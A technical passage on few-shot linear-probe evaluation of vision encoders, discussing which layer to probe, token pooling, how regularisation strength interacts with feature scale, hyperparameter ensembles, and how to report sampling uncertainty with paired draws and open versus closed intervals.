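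A simpler experiment in the same paper is more useful for judging probes. Evci and colleagues added the features of one extra layer to ResNet-50's usual 2,048 and picked, for each task, the layer that gave the best test accuracy. This raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, with larger gains on tasks where ImageNet pretraining helped less (rank correlation −0.75). As a control, they joined the usual features to those of a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, which gave the same number of features. The control came within 1% of the best extra layer, so most of the gain could have come from having more features. Evci and colleagues point out that the second network doubles the computation and that combining networks is a known way to gain accuracy. This makes the control a demanding one, but only the last 1% of the gain is clearly due to the intermediate layers.

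### Eight places to probe in every block

Odonnat and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. A Vision Transformer turns each image patch into a vector called a token and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module mixes information between tokens. A feedforward module then expands each token to a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function (the activation) and shrinks it back. A normalisation step comes before each module, and an addition step after it adds the module's result to its input. Odonnat and colleagues fitted a separate probe on each of the eight intermediate outputs: two normalisations, the attention output, three feedforward steps and two additions. Probes usually use only the last addition in the last block.

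One study tested 15 supervised ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 models, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 datasets and 15 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The models have 340 blocks in total. Fitting a probe to each of eight outputs per block on all 33 datasets gave 89,760 probes, all fitted on full training sets.

The best location beat the standard one by up to about 10 points. For example, the smallest supervised ViT's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose from 60.1% to 70.6%. Averaged over the datasets, the gain for models with 307 million parameters was 4.4 points for ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.8 for AIMv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. These figures are upper bounds, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best of 96 to 320 locations by accuracy on the test images, so some of each gain is due to chance.

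The activation inside the feedforward module was the best kind of output in 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, while the standard kind was best in only 5.9%. This suggests a fixed rule of using the last block's activations, which requires no search. The rule beat the standard location in 63.7% of pairs and recovered 42% of the possible gain on average. However, it lowered the smallest ViT's results by 6.6 points on average across the datasets, because that model's activations were much better in earlier blocks than in the last.

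CIFAR-100 and Quickdraw show how much the location matters for a ranking. Quickdraw consists of hasty line drawings in 345 classes and is the closest of the 18 datasets to handwritten digits.

| Encoder | CIFAR-100: standard | last activations | best | Quickdraw: standard | last activations | best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 75.0 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 42.6 |
| ViT-L | 82.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.6 |
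| ViT-H | 75.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| DINOv2-S | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 91.4 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 63.2 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| DINOv3-S | 79.8 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 62.7 | 59.2 | 62.8 |
| DINOv3-B | 86.5 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| DINOv3-L | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
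| DINOv3-7B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 71.2 |
| AIMv2-L | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 60.7 | 62.7 | 67.6 |
| AIMv2-H | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| AIMv2-1B | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 69.9 |
| AIMv2-3B | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 70.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the 15 models rank in the same order whether the features come from the standard location or the last activations. With the best location for each model, the only notable change is that DINOv3-L falls from fourth to sixth.

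The order of the models does change on Quickdraw. DINOv3-S, the smallest of its family, is fifth at the standard location and eleventh at both alternatives. Larger DINOv3 models encode the drawings better, with accuracy at each model's best location rising steadily with size from 62.8% to 71.2%. But at the standard location, DINOv3-S beats versions with 4 and 14 times as many parameters, so a researcher who probed only there might conclude that making DINOv3 bigger doesn't help much with drawings.

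This fits the overall pattern, in which the possible gain on a dataset rises with its transfer difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). The correlation is partly arithmetic, since a dataset with 1% error can't gain more than one point. The depth of the best location is better evidence that difficulty matters. When Odonnat and colleagues trained the probe on clean CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted images, the best location moved to earlier blocks as the corruption grew.

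The better locations are often wider, and width matters a lot when labels are few. In ViT-L the standard location gives 1,024 numbers and the activations give 4,096. To check whether width explains the gain, Odonnat and colleagues probed the feedforward module's first step, which has the same 4,096 numbers but comes before the nonlinear function. It did worse than the standard location in all four families, by 0.3 to 1.7 points on average. They conclude that width alone doesn't explain the advantage of the activations. But the control is weaker than it looks, because that first step is a linear function of a 1,024-number vector. Averaging over tokens keeps it linear, so at most 1,024 of its 4,096 numbers are independent, while the activations can have many more independent numbers. A fairer control would pass the standard features through a random nonlinear layer as wide as the activations.

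### Class token or average

A Vision Transformer produces one vector per patch, but a linear probe needs one per image. Many models have an extra token, the class token, which summarises the image, and researchers often use it alone. The alternative is to average the patch tokens. Odonnat and colleagues do this for every model because AIMv2 has no class token. This keeps the procedure uniform but may hurt supervised ViT, which learned its ImageNet classes through the class token. Averaging may partly explain why supervised ViT came last on CIFAR-100.

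Ciernik and colleagues tested the alternatives on 20 datasets with nine CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised ViT models. Their baseline is a linear probe on the last layer's class token. The comparison includes attentive probes, which learn how much weight to give each token before a linear classifier makes the prediction. In their main method, the tokens are the class token and the patch average from every layer. The gains over the baseline, in points and averaged over the nine models, were:

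| Features | CIFAR-100 (baseline 85.5%) | SVHN (baseline 56.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, class token and average, linear | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Last layer, all tokens, attentive | +1.7 | +30.3 |
| All layers, class token and average, linear | +2.8 | +24.4 |
| All layers, class token and average, attentive | +3.3 | +27.3 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit. The class token seems to encode that a number is present but lose much of the information about which digit it is. The patch tokens and earlier layers still contain that information, so a digit probe that uses only the class token could badly underestimate what these encoders represent.

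Pooling can also determine how model families rank against each other. Masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing hidden patches, and their training never uses the class token. Ciernik and colleagues found that attending to all the patches worked best for these models. A ranking based on class tokens would put masked autoencoders near the bottom, regardless of the information in their patches.

The attentive probe is not a linear probe, though. For a model with d = 768, its query, key and value matrices hold about 3.5 million weights, compared with 76,900 for a linear probe on CIFAR-100. Ciernik and colleagues trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. Training on 100 images would leave its weights almost entirely unconstrained.

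### Do the better locations help with few labels?

Two datasets in these studies are small enough to count as few-shot tests. Flowers102 has 10 training images per class, and DTD, a collection of textures, has 40. The last-block activations beat the standard location for only two of Odonnat and colleagues' 15 models on Flowers102 and three on DTD, far below the overall rate of 63.7%. Most models already exceed 98% accuracy on Flowers102, which left little room for improvement, but eleven models got worse on DTD.

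Scarce labels may be the reason, since wider features are easier to overfit. But the activations helped 13 of the 15 models on RxRx1, a set of microscope images with about 36 training images per class, though every score was below 10%. On DTD, Ciernik and colleagues gained 4 points by combining all layers, even with a plain linear classifier. These results make it hard to separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the kind of image. A better test would vary the number of labels on one dataset and compare locations at each value.

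Uselis and Oh varied the number of labels, but on a different problem. Their encoders had been trained on clean CIFAR-100, and the probes classified noisy images from the same classes. With about 12 noisy images per class, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet-18 beat the penultimate layer by 1.0 point. On photographs of birds and faces, where they scored the group of images classified least accurately, the advantage reached 3.4 to 27 points with 3% of the labels or fewer. Vision Transformers showed smaller differences. However, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the remaining labelled images, which on noisy CIFAR-100 meant about 3,750 images for a probe fitted on 1,250.

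A 1-shot test has no spare labels for choosing a layer. Choosing each model's layer by its accuracy on the evaluation set would inflate the scores and favour models with more layers. The researcher can instead fix the location in advance, or choose it on a separate dataset and keep it for the others. Odonnat and colleagues collect all eight outputs from every block in a single pass through the encoder, so reporting a second location to check whether the ranking holds takes little extra compute.

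## Fitting the classifier when labels are scarce

The researcher fits the linear classifier on the features of the support set. The main choice is how heavily to penalise large weights. With 50,000 labels, a researcher can set some images aside and use them to compare several penalties. A 1-shot CIFAR-100 task has 100 labels and no spare images for this comparison. Relying on the software's default penalty is also a problem, because it affects different encoders differently.

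### What logistic regression minimises

In scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the library's user guide, the probability that the classifier gives to class c for image x is

p(c | x) = exp(w_c · f(x) + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · f(x) + b_j)

Fitting the classifier means finding the weights and offsets that minimise

½ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + C Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first term is the penalty, half the sum of all the squared weights. The second adds up the loss over the support images, and an image's loss is small when the classifier gives its correct label yᵢ a high probability. Increasing C makes the classifier fit the support labels more closely but allows larger weights. (The guide divides the whole expression by C times the number of support images, but the same weights and offsets minimise it.) The default solver doesn't penalise the offsets.

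Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a penalty even with its default settings, because C defaults to 1. According to the development notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), a new setting called alpha, equal to 1/C, replaces C, which the developers plan to remove in version 1.14. The defaults give the same models as before, but code that sets C will need changing.

The loss is summed over the training images, so the same C gives a weaker penalty when there are more images. Relative to the average loss per image, the penalty has a weight of 1/(C × nk), where nk is the number of training images. At C = 1, that is 1/10 for 1-shot MNIST, 1/100 for 1-shot CIFAR-100 and 1/8,000 for 80-shot CIFAR-100.

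It helps to know what C does to the predictions. At the minimum, every weight vector satisfies

w_c = C Σᵢ ([yᵢ = c] − p(c | xᵢ)) f(xᵢ)

where the square bracket is 1 if image i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. If C is tiny, the weights are tiny too, every probability is close to 1/k, and the sum reduces to Cn(μ_c − μ). Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the class's support images and μ is the average over the whole support set. The classifier then picks the class whose average lies most nearly in the same direction from μ as the new image. The predicted class depends only on which score is highest, so even an extreme penalty leaves a sensible classifier.

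Flat boundaries can nearly always separate the support set at low n, and when they can, the fit approaches the boundaries with the widest margin between the classes as C becomes very large. Raising C therefore moves the probe from comparing images with class averages toward separating the classes as widely as possible. If the support images of a 1-shot task were all equally far apart, every value of C would give the same predictions by symmetry. C matters at 1 shot because real support images are unevenly spaced, with an oak closer to a maple than to a bicycle.

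### The same features at two scales

Suppose encoder B's outputs are encoder A's outputs multiplied by a constant s. The two sets of outputs have the same geometry apart from scale, so a fair test should give both encoders the same score.

Take any weights w for A. For B, the weights w/s give the same scores, because (w/s) · (s f(x)) = w · f(x). The loss is therefore the same, but the penalty is smaller by a factor of s². Written in terms of A's weights, B's objective is

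(1/s²) × ½ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + C Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Multiplying through by s² doesn't move the minimum and gives

½ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + s²C Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

If encoder B's features are encoder A's multiplied by s, fitting an L2-regularised probe on B with inverse penalty strength C is equivalent to fitting one on A with s²C. A probe on B at C = 1 therefore makes the same predictions as a probe on A at C = s². If A's feature vectors have length 1 and B's have length 10, the default C = 1 penalises B 100 times less. This changes the penalty's weight relative to the total training loss more than going from 1 shot to 80 shots at a fixed C.

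Feature vectors can differ in length for incidental reasons, such as width. When the values have the same typical size, a vector with more of them is longer. ViT-L's feedforward activations are four times as wide as its standard output, so with values of the same typical size they would be twice as long and would get a quarter of the penalty. This could account for some of the gain or loss from probing a different location, unless the researcher rescales the features or tunes C separately for each location.

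The effect of a given C depends on how far the features spread around their average, rather than on their length. Adding the same vector to every image's features changes nothing, because the unpenalised offsets cancel it. For example, two encoders might both produce feature vectors of length 1, with a cosine similarity between two typical images of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, which gives 0.2 for the first encoder and 1.8 for the second. At the same C, the first is penalised about nine times as heavily.

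Sucholutsky and Griffiths report neither a value of C nor any normalisation of the features for their 491 models. If they used the defaults, every model had the same C, but its effective strength varied with the scale of the model's features. This probably matters least at 1 shot, where C acts only through the uneven spacing of the support images, and more at 40 or 80 shots. The code in their supplement would show which settings they used, and rerunning the probes on rescaled features would show how much the ranking depends on those settings.

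### Putting the encoders on one scale

The mildest fix for the scale problem is to subtract the average feature vector, then divide the results by a single number for each encoder, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. This preserves relative distances and makes a given C regularize about equally strongly for every encoder. The support images are enough to calculate this divisor.

Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean and divides by that feature's standard deviation. Scikit-learn recommends it for penalised linear models so that the penalty treats all features equally. Unlike dividing every feature by the same number, it changes the geometry, because a feature that barely varied between images now counts as much as one that varied a lot. That helps if the low-variance features distinguish the new classes and hurts if they are mostly noise. The strength of the penalty still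 depends on the number of features, because that number equals the average squared length of a standardised vector. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features therefore gets a penalty about 2.7 times weaker than a Vision Transformer with 768.

In 1-shot MNIST, the means and standard deviations come from only ten images, and a standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter. A researcher can get better estimates from unlabelled training images. This uses extra images but no extra labels, so it belongs in the description of the test.

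Rescaling matters most when a researcher joins features from several sources. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) joined the penultimate features of ten ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, which raised the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 from 73.2% to 79.6%. Networks trained the same way should have features of similar size, but different layers of one network may not. If one layer's features are ten times smaller than another's, they need weights ten times larger to have the same influence on the scores, which makes their penalty 100 times as large. The layer with smaller features will then have little effect on the scores, whatever it encodes. Rescaling each layer separately before joining them avoids this.

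Length normalisation divides each image's feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction. This discards whatever the length encoded, which is useful if the length mostly reflects something like contrast and harmful if it helps tell the classes apart. Normalisation also makes C = 1 a strong penalty. In 1-shot CIFAR-100, the weight vector for each class is then close to that class's one support vector, so the correct class scores at most about 1 point above the others. With 99 other classes, the classifier gives the correct label of its own support images a probability of about e/(e + 99), or 3%. The predictions can still be good, but the probe stays close to the class-average end of its range unless the researcher raises C.

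Researchers who train the classifier by gradient descent sometimes put a batch normalisation layer in front of it. This layer standardises each feature using the current training batch, and at test time it uses running averages collected during training. The result is nearly the same as standardising the features once before training if there are enough images, but with a small support set the batch statistics are noisy and the running averages may not have settled by the end of training. Standardising once is also simpler, since the features never change.

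Searching over C sets a penalty for each encoder without changing the features. If the grid is wide enough, the search exactly cancels any difference in overall scale between encoders, because a tenfold difference in feature length changes the best C by a factor of 100. A grid of 0.1, 1 and 10 is too narrow for that. The search can't correct differences in scale between features within one encoder, and comparing candidate values of C requires labels.

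### Other classifiers on the same features

The simplest alternative is a nearest-class-mean classifier, which has no penalty to set. It averages the support features of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. Expanding the negative squared distance −‖f(x) − μ_c‖² and dropping ‖f(x)‖², which is the same for every class, leaves the score 2μ_c · f(x) − ‖μ_c‖². This is also a linear classifier, with weights 2μ_c and bias −‖μ_c‖². Multiplying all the features by s multiplies every squared distance by s², so the predictions don't depend on the scale of the features.

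At 1 shot, this classifier gives each image the label of its nearest support image. It closely resembles logistic regression with a very strong penalty, and the two give identical predictions when the class averages are equally far from the overall average.

Class averages ignore how the features vary within a class. If the features vary a lot with the brightness of the photograph, for example, brightness can dominate the distances. Logistic regression can learn to discount brightness if there are enough labelled images to show that it is irrelevant. The two methods should therefore perform similarly at 1 shot and diverge as n grows. If an encoder ranks high with logistic regression but low with class averages at 1 shot, the first thing to check is the penalty.

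Ridge classification is the least-squares probe, with targets of 1 and −1, that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used. With the features in a table F (one row per support image, centred) and the centred targets in a table Y, the weights are

W = Fᵀ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The matrix to invert has one row per support image, so it is only 100 × 100 for 1-shot CIFAR-100, however wide the features are. Ridge has the same scale problem as logistic regression. Multiplying F by s multiplies FFᵀ by s², so λ has to grow by s² to give the same predictions.

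Ridge regression has an exact solution, whereas scikit-learn's logistic regression is iterative and by default stops after 100 steps even if it hasn't converged. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the default solver performs worse on poorly scaled data, so an encoder with poorly scaled features may end up with an unfinished fit as well as the wrong penalty. The drawback of ridge is that squared error also penalises the classifier for scoring the correct class above 1, which serves no purpose.

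Small neural networks are the third kind of alternative. Sucholutsky and Griffiths fitted two of these networks, or heads, both with a dropout rate of 0.8. Dropout at this rate randomly sets 80% of the input features to zero at each training step, so the head can't rely on just a few of them. The two-layer head also has a hidden layer with a nonlinear function, so its decision boundaries can curve. Sucholutsky and Griffiths chose the settings in exploratory experiments to make sure training converged stably.

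They used the same settings for every model for consistency, but this can favour some encoders over others. If the features are s times larger, the gradient for each weight is also s times larger, and each change in a weight has s times more effect on the scores. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the scores as fast as it would on the original features with a learning rate s² times larger, which is the same factor as for C. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, reduce the factor to roughly s. An encoder with small-norm features may thus get an undertrained head after the same number of steps. Dropout doesn't correct this, since it removes the same share of the features at any scale.

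Sucholutsky and Griffiths plotted the correlation between representational alignment and CIFAR-100 accuracy separately for all three classifiers, and described the correlations as positive and significant. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one type of classifier. These correlations are weaker evidence against an effect of feature scale, because scale can affect all three classifiers in the same direction. A nearest-class-mean classifier would have been a more independent check.

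### Why tuning is hard with few labels

Without a separate validation set, researchers usually choose a setting by cross-validation. They split the labelled images into parts, fit the classifier on all but one part, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. This doesn't work at 1 shot, because holding out a class's only image leaves the classifier with no example of that class. At 5 shots, five-fold cross-validation fits on four images per class and scores on one each time.

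How well cross-validation works depends on the number of classes as well as the number of shots. In 5-shot CIFAR-100, it tests the classifier on 500 images in total, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. In 5-shot MNIST, it tests on 50 images, and the standard error at the same accuracy is about 7 points. Comparing values of C on the same images reduces the noise in the differences, but a researcher tuning C on 50 digits will often pick a value that scored best by chance.

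Luo, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (March 2026), which introduces the FewTrans benchmark. They chose ten of more than 40 candidate datasets: CIFAR-100, sketches of ImageNet classes, textures, flowers, human actions, satellite images, quick drawings, fungi, plant diseases and aircraft. They excluded datasets that modern models already classify almost perfectly, that have many wrong labels, or whose classes don't have natural-language names.

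FewTrans draws 600 tasks from each dataset. A task usually has 2 to 15 randomly chosen classes and at most 10 training images per class, and the number of images varies between classes. A FewTrans score on CIFAR-100 therefore can't be compared with an n-shot score on all 100 classes, which is a much harder task with the same number of images for every class.

Their tuning experiments used fine-tuning with a DINOv2-small encoder. The settings were the number of passes through the support set (epochs) and the learning rates for the encoder and the classifier. On ten 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, even though the tasks differed only in which examples were drawn. The best learning rate ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005 for the encoder and from 0.01 to 0.2 for the classifier. The settings that worked best on average also differed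 between datasets, with 10 epochs for human actions and 50 for plant diseases.

Differences in the best setting matter only if the other settings are much worse. When accuracy is nearly the same across settings, the best one can fall almost anywhere. The choice mattered a great deal on one EuroSAT task, where accuracy ranged from around 20% to over 60% across the settings tried. Luo and colleagues also found that five-fold cross-validation gave lower accuracy than the settings that worked best on average for the dataset, especially at low shots, whether or not the new images resembled the pretraining data.

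Their solution is to stop looking for the best setting. They call it the hyperparameter ensemble. The researcher fits one classifier for each setting on a grid, averages the classifiers' raw scores for each image, and predicts the class with the highest average. The grid is centred on settings tuned on a separate held-out dataset, and each learning rate also appears at five times and one fifth of its central value. (They describe the grid as 3 × 3 in one place and 3 × 3 × 3, with epochs as the third axis, in another.) The accuracies below are averages over 50 1-shot tasks:

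| | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Best of nine single settings | 71.01% | 61.92% |
| Average of the nine | 59.98% | 61.40% |
| Worst of the nine | 42.48% | 60.45% |
| Ensemble over learning rates | 70.21% | 63.39% |
| Ensemble over learning rates and epochs | 70.72% | 63.28% |

On EuroSAT, the ensemble over learning rates came within a point of the best single setting, even though three of the nine settings scored below 46%. The researcher couldn't have identified that best setting without the evaluation labels. On Aircraft, all nine settings were within 1.5 points of one another, so tuning hardly mattered, and averaging beat all of them. Accuracy changed little when Luo and colleagues changed the grid spacing from 5-fold to 3-fold or 10-fold.

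They also argue that the ensemble is fair because it lowers the scores of methods that are sensitive to their settings. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.38 between a method's sensitivity and the gap between its best setting and its ensemble score. Sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the gap, so the effect is modest.

These results don't transfer directly to linear probes. In fine-tuning, a learning rate that is too high can ruin the pretrained weights, which may be why some EuroSAT settings did so badly. Training a linear probe leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, and even with far too strong a penalty, the probe still classifies by class averages. Linear probes are therefore probably much less sensitive to their settings than these figures suggest. The argument about cross-validation still applies, because it depends only on the number of labels.

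Ensembling also suits linear probes, because averaging the scores of several linear classifiers gives another linear probe, whose weights and offsets are the averages of theirs. A researcher can fit the probe at, say, seven values of C from 0.001 to 1,000 and average the weights and offsets. This takes seven times the compute of one fit, and one fit takes very little. Classifiers fitted with a large C have larger weights and therefore larger scores, so they will dominate a plain average. Dividing each classifier's scores by their typical size before averaging gives every value of C a similar influence.

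### Tuning on a large validation set

Luo and colleagues cite CLIP as an example of work that tunes the classifier's settings on a large validation set from the same dataset. They object that someone with only a few labelled images wouldn't have such a set. On CIFAR-100, a validation set of 5,000 images would hold 50 times as many labels as a 1-shot support set, and anyone who had those labels would do better to train on them.

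The objection is right if the score is meant to predict what a user with n labels per class will get. In that case, the procedure can use only the support set, other datasets and unlabelled images. A fixed setting chosen on a held-out dataset and an ensemble over a grid both meet this requirement.

A researcher comparing representations may instead want to know how well a linear classifier fitted on n labels per class can do on these features with a well-chosen penalty. Tuning C on a large validation set is a better way to measure this, because it removes the effect of feature scale and keeps an encoder from ranking lower just because the default C suited it badly. The resulting score is higher than a user would get in practice, and "1-shot" describes only the images used to fit the weights. That is acceptable if the validation images are separate from the evaluation set and the researcher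 reports how many there were. Choosing C by accuracy on the evaluation set is not acceptable for either purpose, because each encoder then gets credit for its luckiest setting.

Fitting a probe with C = 1 on every encoder's raw features doesn't answer either question well. A user with few labels could at least rescale the features, which needs no labels, and a researcher comparing representations wants to exclude the effect of scale. If a published ranking rests on this setup, the quickest test is to refit the probes on the same draws at C = 0.01, 1 and 100. Encoders that change rank between the three runs are too close to order without tuning.

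## Drawing the examples and stating the uncertainty

Even with the classifier's settings fixed, an n-shot score depends partly on chance. It can change with the labelled images drawn to train the probe, the images in the evaluation set, and the encoder's random initialization, which affects the features it learns. Averaging over more draws reduces only the noise from the choice of labelled images.

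### Which labelled images the draw contains

In the 1-shot EuroSAT tests that Luo and colleagues ran with DINOv2-small, the 95% interval for accuracy on a single task ran from under 50% to over 80%, a spread they attribute to the choice of training images. Earlier studies often averaged about three tasks, or used just one, and gave no error bars. If single-task scores vary by 15 points either way, an average of three still varies by almost 9 points, and a new random seed can change how the models rank. An average of 600 tasks, the number FewTrans uses per dataset, varies by about 0.6 points.

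Those runs used fine-tuning, but linear probes don't seem much steadier. In the FewTrans tests of CLIP's image encoder, the 95% margin on EuroSAT was ±1.0 points for a linear probe and ±0.9 for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 it was ±0.8 for both. The tasks also vary in their number of classes and images, which adds to the spread for both methods.

A test with fewer classes generally needs more draws. An unrepresentative example mostly hurts the accuracy of its own class, and the total score averages over the classes. If the classes vary independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation of the score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of classes. A 10-class MNIST score would then vary about three times as much between draws as a CIFAR-100 score at the same n.

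*Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples its examples carefully, using the same 20 draws for every method and spreading the reuse of images evenly across them. Methods with random training are run with three optimiser seeds per draw, and the three results are averaged first so that the sample size is 20 rather than 60. Treating all 60 runs as independent could make the margin of error up to √3 times too narrow. Logistic regression doesn't need the extra seeds, but the neural-network heads that Sucholutsky and Griffiths fitted do, because dropout is random.

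Someone with one set of labelled images gets one draw, so the spread between draws is more useful to them than the margin on the average. The same biomedical study therefore also reports the average of the worst four of 20 draws. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro et al., 2024) found that current methods and benchmarks don't reliably measure performance on an individual task.

### The size of the evaluation set

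If a probe has true accuracy p and N independent evaluation images, the 95% margin on its measured accuracy is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

In Sucholutsky and Griffiths's CIFAR-100 tests, N shrinks as n grows. At 75% accuracy, the margins for one draw are:

| Shots | Evaluation images | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | ±0.9 |
| 5 | 9,500 | ±0.9 |
| 10 | 9,000 | ±0.9 |
| 20 | 8,000 | ±0.9 |
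| 40 | 6,000 | ±1.1 |
| 80 | 2,000 | ±1.9 |

The variation between draws adds to this. The paper doesn't state how many draws each score averages, though the code in its supplement should show it. If each score comes from a single draw, it is hard to tell which of two models a point apart at 80 shots is better.

Drawing the support set from CIFAR-100's training images leaves all 10,000 test images for evaluation at every n, for a margin of ±0.85. A researcher using only the test images can split them into five parts and evaluate on each part in turn, with the other four as the 80-shot support set. Each image is then evaluated exactly once, so the margin from the evaluation images is also ±0.85, although the five support sets overlap heavily.

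The margin of error is widest at 50% accuracy, so hard tests need more images. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that picking a different test subset from the same pool could noticeably change models' scores and ranking on BLINK, a benchmark where models typically score between 30% and 60%.

Repeating a test on the same evaluation images doesn't show how much the score depends on which images were chosen. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, ran one model three times and got standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns that these can't show whether two models differ, because the choice of test items is the larger source of uncertainty.

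*Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) identifies events from optical-fibre signals turned into images, and it combines both sources of uncertainty. Over 20 draws, accuracy averaged 96.81% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The 720 test images contribute about 0.66 points by the formula above (without the factor 1.96). The squares of independent errors add, so the uncertainty of one draw is √(0.42² + 0.66²) = 0.78 points. Averaging the 20 draws cuts the 0.42 to about 0.09 but does not change the 0.66. The real uncertainty may be larger, since images recorded in the same session can resemble one another.

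### The encoder's own training seed

Two encoders that differ only in the random seed of their pretraining have different features and will usually get different scores. This doesn't matter to someone choosing between two downloadable models, who only needs to compare those particular weights. But showing that one training method beats another requires several encoders trained with each method, and public libraries usually offer only one. More draws or evaluation images can't make up for having only one. If scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an assumed figure), the gap between two single encoders would have a margin of error of about ±1.4 points from this source alone.

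### Comparing two encoders on the same draws

Suppose a researcher wants to measure the gap between two encoders to within half a point, and each encoder's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between draws. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) With separate draws for each encoder, the variance of the gap is 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 per pair of draws. The number of draws needed for a 95% margin of ±0.5 is

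m = (1.96/0.5)² × 4.5 ≈ 69

or about 70 for each encoder.

If both encoders use the same draws, a support set with odd examples tends to lower both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. With a correlation ρ between the two scores, the variance of the gap becomes 2 × 1.5² × (1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 the variance is 0.9, and about 14 draws suffice. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few draws, and Student's t-distribution raises it to 17.

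The correlation can be lower than 0.8. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, measured 0.675 between two combinations of encoder and classifier on tasks made from photographs of traffic signs. With that correlation, the researcher needs about 23 draws. A margin of ±0.5 is not enough to detect a true gap of half a point reliably, because the estimated gap will fall below 0.5 about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many draws.

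Pairing also reduces the uncertainty from the evaluation images, because only the images that one encoder gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If these make up 10% of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, the margin from the evaluation set is about ±0.6 points for a single draw. Averaging over draws lowers it somewhat, but the evaluation set may still be the main limit on detecting a half-point gap.

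A paired test can find a difference too small to matter, so a report should give the size of the gap with the p-value. Luo and colleagues compared fine-tuning to LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, on what they describe as 6,000 shared tasks. LoRA led by 0.85 points on average, with p = 9 × 10⁻⁷. They call the difference minimal because it is only 0.22 times its standard deviation across tasks.

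But their published figures fit 50 tasks per dataset, not the stated 600. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 2.24 points, or 0.55 standard deviations. The reported p-value of 0.0003 is what that gap would give over 50 tasks, whereas 600 tasks would give a t-statistic of about 13 and a far smaller p-value. The lack of a significant difference on six datasets is therefore weaker evidence of a tie than it would be with 600 tasks.

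### Intervals that describe the sampler

Many few-shot benchmarks sample hundreds of small tasks from one dataset, then compute a margin of error from the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. This assumes that the tasks are independent, but they reuse the same images.

In the test split that Lafargue and colleagues used, the texture dataset DTD has 840 images. A task with five classes, five support images and 15 evaluation images per class uses 100 images. The usual 600 tasks therefore draw 60,000 images in total, so each image appears about 71 times on average. Sampling more tasks would shrink the margin of error toward zero without adding any new images. The interval measures how much the average would change if someone resampled tasks from the same 840 images, but not how much it would change with new photographs of textures.

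Lafargue and colleagues call these closed intervals. Their correction is to sample without replacement, so that no image appears in two tasks, and to stop when the images run out. They call the results open intervals. DTD then yields only eight tasks. For logistic regression on CLIP features, they got:

| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy, images reused | Accuracy, images used once |
|---|---|---|---|
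| DTD | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw | 7.7 million | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

Averaged over all the results the paper lists for nine datasets, the open intervals are about four times as wide as the closed ones. The paper gives the factor as 3.8 but swaps the two kinds of interval. On Quickdraw the open interval is narrower, because 600 tasks use a tiny part of the images and sampling without replacement allows many more tasks.

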